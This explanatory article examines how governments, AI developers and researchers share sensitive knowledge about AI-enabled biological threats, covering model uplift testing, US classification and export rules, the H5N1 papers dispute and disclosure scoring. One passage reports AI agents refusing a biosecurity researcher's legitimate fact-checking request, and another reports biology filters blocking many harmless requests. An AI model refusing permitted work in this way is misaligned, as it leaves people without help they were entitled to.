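# How government, industry and academia share sensitive knowledge about AI-enabled biological threats

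## Who knows what about AI and biological weapons

An AI-enabled biological threat arises when someone could use AI to help make, obtain or release a biological weapon (a pathogen or toxin meant to do harm). Governments, AI companies and biologists have spent several years trying to work out how serious the threat is, and they need one another's knowledge to do it. Companies know how their models behave, intelligence services know what hostile states and terrorists have attempted, and biologists know which laboratory steps are hard. Much of this knowledge is dangerous in itself, so its holders guard it, and most arrangements for sharing it are still voluntary. The US Department of Homeland Security sent the President a report on the subject in 2024, and debate over who should share what with whom has grown since.

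The systems at issue are mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People want to know how much *uplift* such a model gives, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, usually compared with having only the internet. A model that can work out why an experiment failed may give a good deal of uplift, while one that only recites a textbook gives almost none, because the textbook is already available.

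### What each party holds

Unlike outsiders, an AI company can run its model without safeguards and read what its users type. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for biological risk in 2026, it did much of the work on a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests removed. Outside experts could test that version only because Anthropic invited them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of possible misuse by users and found intent hard to establish because sophisticated actors can hide their motives.

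A company can also see only what happens on its own servers. Many specialised biological AI tools are free to download, and their makers have no record of what people do with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey of leading tools in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Intent is hard to judge because much of biology is *dual-use research*, which is done for good ends but has results that could also cause harm. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). A filter that stops people making weapons will therefore also stop some people making vaccines. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin,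 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were catching too many harmless requests, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, set AI agents to check the facts in his own review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model he tried refused, so he did the checking by hand (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*).

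Governments have records of what real adversaries have tried, including which states ran weapons programmes, which groups sought a microbiologist, and where they got stuck. They also employ specialists who study these weapons to defend against them. Much of what these people know is *classified information*, which a government has formally restricted, on security grounds, to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. A *security clearance* is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see such material. An AI company's best biologist may have no clearance and, if she is a foreign citizen, little chance of getting one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review prepared with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, adds that data on how states use AI is especially likely to be classified.

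University and non-profit researchers know the biology first-hand, including bench skills learned only through practice. They also build many of the tests that companies run on their models, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Turner's list of active groups includes SecureBio, Active Site, RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. These researchers rarely see user logs or intelligence reports, and they work with models without safeguards only by invitation.

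Firms that make DNA to order turn genetic sequences designed on a computer into physical molecules, without which the sequences cannot infect anyone. Most of these firms belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, published by the AI news site Transformer, explains that consortium members check both the order and the customer. Membership is voluntary, however, and a buyer can split purchases among several suppliers so that no single firm sees them all. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that existing US screening rules cover federally funded research and do not bind every private supplier.

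### Why no party can judge the risk alone

In a hypothetical case, a customer of an AI company spends three weeks asking a chatbot why a cell culture keeps failing. The questions are competent and could come from any vaccine laboratory. In the same month, a DNA firm ships the customer an order that passes its checks. An intelligence agency has a two-year-old report that a militant group was looking for someone with this training. A university virologist who saw the chatbot's answers could tell in ten minutes whether they would fix the experiment or waste another month. Individually, none of the four has much cause for alarm. Combining their information might give them cause, or it might show that the customer is a doctoral student and the answers are useless.

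Pooling the pieces is risky, however. To get the virologist's opinion, the company must send her the answers, and if they are good, it has circulated working advice. To tell the company which questions should worry it, the agency must disclose where the militants got stuck. That shows every listener which problem to solve, and it may expose whoever informed on the group. Biosecurity specialists use the term *information hazard* for true information whose spread could enable harm. An account of why earlier attempts failed saves a terrorist time only if it is accurate, and nobody can take it back once it is out.

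Bengio and colleagues warn that scientists who study how much AI helps with weapons, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security law or a treaty such as the Biological Weapons Convention. So researchers often measure how much AI helps with a harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer how much it would help with a weapon.

### The directions in which knowledge flows

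Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies need government intelligence about threats to ground theoretical risks in real data. Without it, a company designing a filter has to guess which requests a real weapons programme would make. In return, she writes, agencies need rapid and consistent reports of suspicious behaviour on the companies' systems, with sensitive details removed. Companies can also share what they have learned about their models' abilities, which an agency could otherwise discover only by testing the models itself.

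Companies also have reason to warn each other. A user banned by one company can open an account with another, and a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses separate indicators for sharing with companies and sharing with government, and counts sharing with companies only where it goes beyond public disclosure. Separate indicators make sense because a firm may share information freely with officials but not with its competitors.

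Promises of this kind can be very loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI, the maker of the Grok models, a score of 25 per cent for information sharing. The company's framework commits it to little. It says xAI "may" give government agencies unredacted findings and "may" notify the police of an imminent threat if it decides this is warranted.

All of these parties also exchange information and access with researchers. Biologists supply tests and judge whether a model's answers would work. In return, they want access to models, results and some information about the real threat. Anthropic, for instance, built two of its biological tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Sometimes the exchange is only a conversation, as at the June 2025 roundtable of academic, industry and government experts that the Federation of American Scientists describes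 in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, work closely with intelligence and biosecurity agencies and use classified data to shape their tests. Intelligence could then inform a test without being shown to every test-taker.

Bettelheim and Owens reported in September 2026 that AI companies and federal officials in the United States still relied on voluntary consultation about these risks. Hersman called the way the two sides handled a dispute over an Anthropic model that summer a "pickup game", with the players making up the rules as they went.

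### Why the cyber model does not transfer directly

Computer security is an obvious model to copy. Firms in many industries already belong to information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), member-run bodies through which firms in the same sector exchange threat warnings with each other and with government. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program typically tells its maker privately, and the details are published after the maker issues a patch. The flaw needs to stay secret for weeks or months, and publishing it then helps everyone who has yet to install the patch.

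In biology, this sequence fails at the patching step. If someone works out how a virus might evade an existing vaccine, a new one has to go through design, trials, manufacture and distribution, so a weakness published on the first day may stay open for years. The delay also makes a head start less useful. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave cyber defenders controlled access first. A few weeks' lead helps people who repair software a lot, but helps people who develop drugs far less. DNA screening is a partial exception, since a supplier can update its screening software quickly. But the gap closes only if every supplier does so, and no rule in the United States binds them all.

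Warnings about biological attacks are also harder to assess because the attacks are so rare. Hersman writes that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and that the path from a model's ability to its misuse is clear. A bank that receives a warning can compare it with last week's attacks. An analyst who receives a warning of a biological attack has almost nothing to compare it with, and can hardly tell a run of false alarms from a run of thwarted plots.

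Testing also provides weaker evidence about biological capability than about cyber capability. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a real computer system. OpenAI could therefore state flatly in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. Nobody can lawfully run the biological equivalent, so a company reporting on biology has to rely on proxies and expert opinion. The company therefore shares an estimate, and the recipient needs to know how it was made, but those details are often the sensitive part.

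### What the models can do in late 2026, and who doubts it

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed assessments, and it uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The company says it cannot be sure whether its models do this, and since 2025 it has treated its strongest ones as if they did. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model would cross it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

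Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold. Biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from it gave it a median uplift score of 2, which on the company's scale means that it "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. They found that it was very strong at planning and reviewing literature, but that it had poor strategic judgement and weak original ideas, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, and a third scored it at zero.

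Its successor, Mythos 5.2, followed in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to repeat without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with another recent Claude model. But no team's plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold, but doubts that this method would detect a model that crossed it. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the public gets Fable 5.2, the version with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

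Many informed people still think the case for alarm is weak, mainly because a would-be attacker must get equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult procedures by hand, none of which a chatbot does. Chan and colleagues find support for this argument in the trials so far. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access got a little further through them. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, however, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

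Sceptics also argue that people who want to kill at random seldom have the biological expertise and resources to do it with a pathogen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this argument and describes the warnings as resting on limited evidence. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reported in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) ("The day AI gives birth to a biological weapon") that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counters that if a lack of skill is what holds back people with ill intent, the danger is that the skill becomes easy to acquire.

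The physical argument is the stronger of the two, but its evidence dates quickly. In December 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere reviewed the literature and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment and put its models close to its "high risk" level. The laboratory trial that most encourages the sceptics used models more than a year old. Much of the case for alarm, meanwhile, rests on opinion, which cannot establish what a model does in the laboratory. In a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

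Part of the disagreement arises because some people have evidence that others cannot see. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators report their results in varying detail, and sometimes withhold them entirely as too sensitive. Sceptics who ask for proof may therefore be asking for unpublishable results, and when a company announces a danger, it is asking outsiders to trust tests it designed and graded itself. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's conclusion about its September model, therefore urges the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

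## Deciding what must be held back

An AI company chooses what to leave out of a published safety report and can quickly change its mind. When an intelligence agency marks a file "Secret", however, the rule binds everyone who later handles the file. An official who gives it to a virologist without a clearance may be committing a crime, even if there are good reasons to share it. Outsiders can't see what is withheld in either case, so anyone who wants to pool knowledge about AI and biology has to ask who is withholding each piece and on what authority.

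### From open publication to classification

American law and custom provide five main levels of restriction, the lowest of which is no restriction. Anyone who produces a finding may normally publish it, and university scientists usually do. Publication makes the finding available to everyone at once, including people the author would not have chosen to share it with.

A holder can also withhold information voluntarily. Scientists leave a method out of a paper, editors turn a paper down, and companies describe a dangerous test in one vague sentence. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that since 2003 many journal editors have accepted a duty to consider whether what they print could be used for weapons. Anyone may withhold information in this way and decide who sees what was left out. The decision binds only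 the holder and people who have signed a contract to keep quiet, so a second laboratory that makes the same discovery is free to publish it. Officials can ask for restraint but cannot require it. The US health department once tried to persuade a journal not to print a paper on security grounds, and failed.

*Controlled unclassified information* is unclassified US government information that law or policy requires its holders to protect. President Obama created the category in 2010 to replace the various labels agencies had been using, such as "For Official Use Only". An agency may apply it only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy already calls for protection, not because an official judges a document to be sensitive. The label can cover what a contractor or university produces for the government, but not what a company discovers independently. Readers need a lawful government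 purpose but no security clearance. An agency can therefore show a marked document to an AI company's uncleared biologist if she is helping with the agency's work, but she may not post it online or send it to a friend at another firm.

Export controls can apply to information that no one has marked as restricted. The Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled goods and technology that includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with technical information about them, and holders must work out whether their material is on it. Sending listed information abroad may require a licence, as may explaining it to a foreign citizen inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export". Violators, including AI companies, risk fines, and individuals also risk prison.

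Most university research escapes these controls because the rules exempt "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption lasts only as long as the results are free to circulate, so research loses it if a funding agency insists on a security review before publication. A scientist who works on a listed pathogen and, out of caution, shows her results only to trusted colleagues may need a government licence to show them to a colleague from Brazil.

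The most restrictive label is classification. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials they have authorized in writing to classify information. They may do so only if the government owns the information, controls it or had it produced, and if it falls into one of eight categories. Two of these are scientific matters relating to national security and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The level is "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Every reader then needs a clearance and an approved room or computer, and few biology departments have such rooms or computers.

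Under the order, pooling facts that are harmless individually may also produce a classified compilation, if the combination reveals something that none of them did alone. In the earlier example of the chatbot customer, an agency that put the company's logs next to the DNA order and the virologist's opinion might create a classified document from three unclassified ones, and then be unable to show it to the people who supplied them.

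Agencies also write their own classification guides, so two agencies can treat the same AI test result differently. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security called for common guidance on classifying information about AI and weapons of mass destruction (FedScoop, *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*).

### Where the power to classify stops

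The ownership condition matters most for AI. If a company discovers, with its own staff and money, that its model gives good advice on a dangerous procedure, no official can classify that finding, because the government neither produced it nor controls it. If the company sends a copy to an agency, the agency can restrict that copy and whatever its analysts add, but the order gives it no authority over the company's original.

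A government contractor, licensee or grantee who comes across information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the inventor received no public funding.

Scientific research has some protection from classification, even when the government paid for it. The order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research information that is not clearly related to national security. They also may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and if they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. Officials still have to judge what is "clearly related". A study of how a virus spreads between mammals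 is basic science, but it may also interest people running a weapons programme.

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, is an older directive that covers research grants. The Reagan administration was worried at the time that the Soviet bloc was harvesting American science, although a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the losses. The directive largely favours openness, keeping the products of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the agency must use classification, and should decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant. Officials therefore have roughly two options, to classify the work or to leave it unrestricted.

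However, the directive bars restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and those statutes include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, gave the administration a loophole. The directive also covers only federally funded research, which in 2013 made up about 53 per cent of basic research and 39 per cent of applied research in the United States.

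The current administration still speaks of openness in research but has tightened control over who takes part. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and more secure, and plans to bar funding of fundamental research at high-risk entities, such as listed Chinese military companies. It also promises automated vetting of grant proposals and faster security clearances. These measures screen people and institutions but do not help a scientist decide whether to publish a particular paragraph.

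Nuclear weapons data, by contrast, is secret by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to review it first and judge the damage its release could do. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the government has argued that the rule covers information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to a private author.

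Biology has no such statute, and one would be hard to write. Bomb design began in government laboratories and has little use outside them. The facts that matter for a biological weapon are hard to separate from those that hospitals, farms and vaccine makers use daily, and a law that made them secret from the moment of discovery would restrict far more doctors than terrorists. But without such a law, American officials have few options when an unclassified laboratory produces dangerous results, as they found in 2011.

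### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu seldom passes from one person to another, but it often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat. Each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sent his to Nature. NIH learned how sensitive the results were only after both papers had been submitted.

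The government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, law and security. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts that the manuscripts began arriving by FedEx on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The members argued over them for five and a half weeks. On 21 November they recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would see. The board had never before asked for such a restriction.

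It also urged the government to build a secure channel for sharing the missing details, because none existed. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that his group had studied a very similar scenario about five years earlier, concluded that such a channel would be necessary and told the board, to no effect. The editors of both journals would consider cutting the papers only if genuine researchers could get the full versions, so the plan depended on creating that channel.

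GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explained that export law was one obstacle to sharing the papers with a limited group that winter. By reluctantly agreeing to limited distribution, Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption for fundamental research, so both American and Dutch export controls applied. When the board met again in March 2012, foreign experts could read the revised papers only after both governments had issued export licences, and only in paper copies that they had to return.

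Freedom-of-information laws were another difficulty, since a foreign government that received the details might have had to release them to anyone who asked. There was also a risk that countries would stop sending flu samples if the United States withheld the results, since WHO members had agreed in 2011 on a framework for sharing both the samples and the benefits of research on them. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that the legal rules made it impossible to set up selective release quickly.

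Classification would not have helped, because one of the laboratories was in Rotterdam. Many of the people who most needed the details also worked in countries where the virus was circulating, and they had no prospect of getting a US security clearance.

Accounts differ on whether officials had ruled out a system for restricted sharing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled officials saying that a system "for only some people and not others" would not be possible. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), officials told the members that they had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. In practice, the board had to choose between full publication and none.

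The NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which described a less dangerous virus, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some revision. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains both positions. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the data. Both sides saw a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

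It is hard to say how much the missing channel affected the vote, because much else had changed since November. The researchers had clarified how deadly the altered viruses were to ferrets, a WHO meeting made up mostly of flu researchers had backed full publication, and security officials had given the board a classified briefing. But Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who dissented, wrote that officials had merely "kicked the can down the road" by removing the middle option, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He also complained that NIH had slanted the meeting towards publication. NIH denied this, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge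 it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

The government accepted the board's advice in April. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins wrote that the information "must be shared with those who are poised to realize the benefits". Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier had to wait for a licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending the revised manuscript to Science as an export. It granted the licence in late April, and the paper appeared in June.

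Nature's editors decided they would no longer consider cutting key details or limiting them to selected readers, while Science's editors supported an international system for sharing them with people who needed to know. The Congressional Research Service explained that, for such a system to work, someone would have to define the information it covered, store it, vet the readers, punish those who passed it on and get it lawfully across borders. Its briefing suggested that enough federal money might overcome these problems, since the government already vets the scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Researchers first tried something similar in 2025, with sensitive findings on DNA screening.

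### Scoring a finding before release

The board saw the flu papers after the experiments were over and the manuscripts were with the journals. David Relman, one of the six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, called this "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose a procedure that begins before a project is approved. They wrote it for the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND, to cover any information hazard the centre might create, including through its work on AI.

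In a hypothetical study, a team asks beginners to grow brewing yeast, some with help from an AI model and some with only the internet. The model makes little difference except at stage six, where people without it tend to give up. The team now knows the overall result and which stage stops people, and it has transcripts of the model's answers that got people past it. This information is harmless for yeast, but a similar stage might hold up someone growing a dangerous organism.

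While drafting the proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to create or worsen an information hazard. If she answers "no" and her managers agree, she can skip the remaining questions about the hazard. She answers "maybe", so she must describe the information, who might exploit it, how bad the harm could be and what she would do to reduce it. She must also describe the project's benefits, such as helping AI companies learn where to put their safeguards.

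Once the managers approve the project, she completes a longer form within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint. Four of its 16 questions ask her to score likelihoods from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). Another four yield scores for consequences, from negligible to catastrophic. Suppose she gives the likelihoods 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the consequences 2, 1, 3 and 2. The averages are 3 and 2. The procedure turns these into "anchored" scores, which in this simple case stay at 3 and 2, and looks them up in a five-by-five matrix that sorts findings into four groups:

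| Risk group | What the matrix recommends |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Carry on, and publish without the hazardous methods or data |
| High | Carry on, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Scores of 3 and 2 fall in the intermediate group. The team can publish that AI help mattered at a single stage, but it withholds the transcripts and probably the identity of the stage. The researcher completes both forms again when the project ends, before publication, because hazards can turn up unexpectedly. In 2001, for example, scientists working on pest control accidentally found a change to a mouse virus that made vaccination against it ineffective.

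The managers make the final decision. They can consult a panel of internal and external experts on hard cases, but they do not have to follow its advice. This arrangement is quick and cheap, but it means the organisation judges its own work using scores from the person who wants to publish it.

The numbers also look more reliable than they are. Atanda and colleagues point out that the matrix puts a 0.01 per cent chance in the same box as a 1 per cent chance, although the expected harm from a catastrophe of a given size is a hundred times greater at 1 per cent. For rare but grave events, they recommend estimating the expected harm directly. Experts will still disagree. The NSABB had its own analytical tools for weighing the flu papers and still split 12 to 6, and it conceded that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

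### Getting a finding out of a classified file

Suppose an intelligence agency also has the yeast result in a Secret report. An informant has told the agency that a militant group abandoned a project at a point much like stage six, and an analyst has noticed that AI models are good at this kind of problem. AI companies could use the analyst's conclusion, but they don't need to know about the informant.

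The usual solution is a *tear line*, the point in a classified report below which the analyst rewords the text for readers with a lower clearance or none. Above the line, she gives the group's name, the dates, the stage and the informant's access. Below it, she might write, "AI models may help beginners most when an experiment has stalled. Developers should test for this ability first." The agency can send those two sentences to a company whose staff have no clearances.

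Executive Order 13526 supports the practice without using the term. It requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level, so the analyst can see which portions may be shared. It also tells officials, whenever practicable, to put classified material in an addendum if there is only a small amount of it, or to prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. Deleting names is often not enough. If only three people knew why the group gave up, the words "one group stopped at this stage" could get one of them killed, so the analyst leaves out any mention of the group. She also has to compare her text with what the agency has already released, in case a reader could combine the two to work out what she withheld.

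Because the company receives the conclusion without the evidence, it cannot tell whether the advice rests on one informant, on five, or only on a study about yeast. The agency can help by stating how confident it is, which usually reveals little about the source. The text below the line is unclassified but may still be unfit for publication. The agency may be able to mark it as controlled unclassified information, which would let the company's testers use it but not post it.

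### The argument over openness

Many scientists think researchers should share every unclassified result, along with everything another laboratory needs to repeat the experiment. Their best argument is that secrecy hides mistakes. The second flu review offers two examples. Relman said he had too little time to assess new data that no peer reviewer had yet checked. Osterholm thought the classified briefing had influenced many of his colleagues. He described it as among the most incomplete and useless he had ever attended, but nobody without a clearance can check whether he was right.

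Openness also helps defenders, who far outnumber attackers and are harder to list in advance. A vaccine developer or an animal health officer in Indonesia may need a result that no committee in Washington would have thought to send. Restrictions can reduce the amount of research, because some universities refuse grants that require a security review and some scientists avoid fields in which they cannot publish. They may also fail to keep information secret, because researchers describe unfinished work at seminars and a foreign journal can lawfully print what an American one has declined.

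Supporters of restriction reply that publishing a dangerous method is a worse mistake than withholding a safe one, because a journal can print a withheld method later but can't take back a published one. "You can't unring a bell," Osterholm told his colleagues. Arturo Casadevall, another member of the board, disliked the idea of redaction until the data persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Atanda and colleagues add the case of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. His group set up a rudimentary laboratory using what it had read. But the large-scale attack it planned never happened, so the case is also some evidence that published papers alone are not enough to carry one out.

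In 2013 the Congressional Research Service observed that anyone who wanted to copy the flu experiments would need further knowledge and skill, even with the methods in hand. A capable AI model might now supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A published method may therefore be more useful to an unskilled reader than it used to be. But withholding a method achieves less if a model can work out the missing step, and which effect is larger will vary from one finding to the next.

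The case for openness is strongest for conclusions, especially evidence of how much AI models help, because the public cannot judge the companies' claims without it. The case is weakest for working instructions, because defenders can often get them by asking, while attackers cannot. For the yeast study, a sensible compromise would be to publish the size of the effect and give the transcripts to an independent team of vetted scientists, who could repeat the experiment and publish whether they got the same result.

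## Giving government bodies their roles

Scientists must be vetted before a company can give them sensitive transcripts, but it isn't obvious who would do the vetting in the United States. Some federal agencies have expertise in pathogens, others in terrorism, and one tests AI models. Two administrations have moved responsibilities among them since 2023. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) seemed for a while to be the natural centre of the work, but the office that had led it closed in spring 2026.

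### Six jobs for government

Suppose an AI company repeats the yeast study with its newest model and finds that beginners now get past the stage where others give up. To learn whether this matters for a weapon, the company needs someone to bring its engineers together with biologists and intelligence analysts (convening) and someone to tell them whether real groups have failed at a similar stage (supplying threat knowledge). An outsider should run the model and check the result (testing). Someone must decide how much help is too much, so that the next company faces the same limit (setting standards). If a customer later seems to be using the model to make a pathogen, the company needs somewhere to report it (receiving reports). If the customer turns out to be a criminal, or the company ignores a legal duty, someone has to make arrests or impose fines (enforcing).

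One body could in principle do all six jobs, but some of them conflict. People speak less freely in front of an official who can fine them. In the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names.

Secrecy causes a similar conflict. A standard for AI companies is more useful if anyone can read it, criticise it and see the reasons for its limits. But an agency that holds intelligence on weapons programmes works in secret with cleared staff, so officials who know the real reason for a limit may be unable to explain it publicly.

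Dividing the jobs also has a drawback, because each agency then has to pass on what it knows. In the yeast example, a tester who never learns where the militants got stuck may spend a month measuring the wrong stage. DHS warned in 2024 that the spread of AI work across agencies could hinder information sharing, FedScoop reported.

### The 2024 report to the President

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave DHS 180 days to report on how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. DHS gave the task to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which it had formed in 2018 from two older offices. According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. Much of their work was on radiation detectors, air samplers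 that check cities for pathogens, and training for local officials.

The office had a mixed record. It had made progress on problems that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had been pointing out since 2018, but more needed fixing, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). It was good at getting people to meet. An opinion article in The Hill says officials in Seattle explained that the committees for the air-sampling programme were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. The article credits that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States, although the samplers were not meant to detect that disease.

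The Energy Department handled part of the work on AI threats even when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was in the lead. For its AI report, the DHS WMD office consulted the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside firms that evaluate models. According to MeriTalk, the office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and it became public on 21 June. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that the report concentrated on chemistry and biology because AI had advanced further in those fields and because the Energy Department was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats.

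Callahan said the work had left her "more sanguine", because physically making a weapon was still hard and the developers were keen to cooperate. She wanted to give them guidance on stopping an attacker at any of the many steps between an idea and a weapon. The companies had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but she told FedScoop they were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

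### What became of the recommendations

DHS does not seem to have published any account of how its recommendations fared, so one has to infer their fate from later policy.

The office wanted agencies to agree on common classification guidance for AI and CBRN weapons. None has been published, though a classified version may exist.

It also proposed *safe-harbour reporting*, a legal promise that people who report a danger in good faith will not suffer for it. Callahan said this should make laboratory workers and equipment sellers feel able to report anything odd, and let someone who had accidentally created a new hazard report it without fear of prosecution. She thought the protection from prosecution might need new regulation, which her office was not requesting.

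*Threat training* was for model evaluators and for red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Those who passed a background check or held a clearance would learn about specific high-risk materials and how they might spread. Now, companies instead give government testers access to their models. These testers can work in classified settings, while the companies' own red teams get less of the secret background information.

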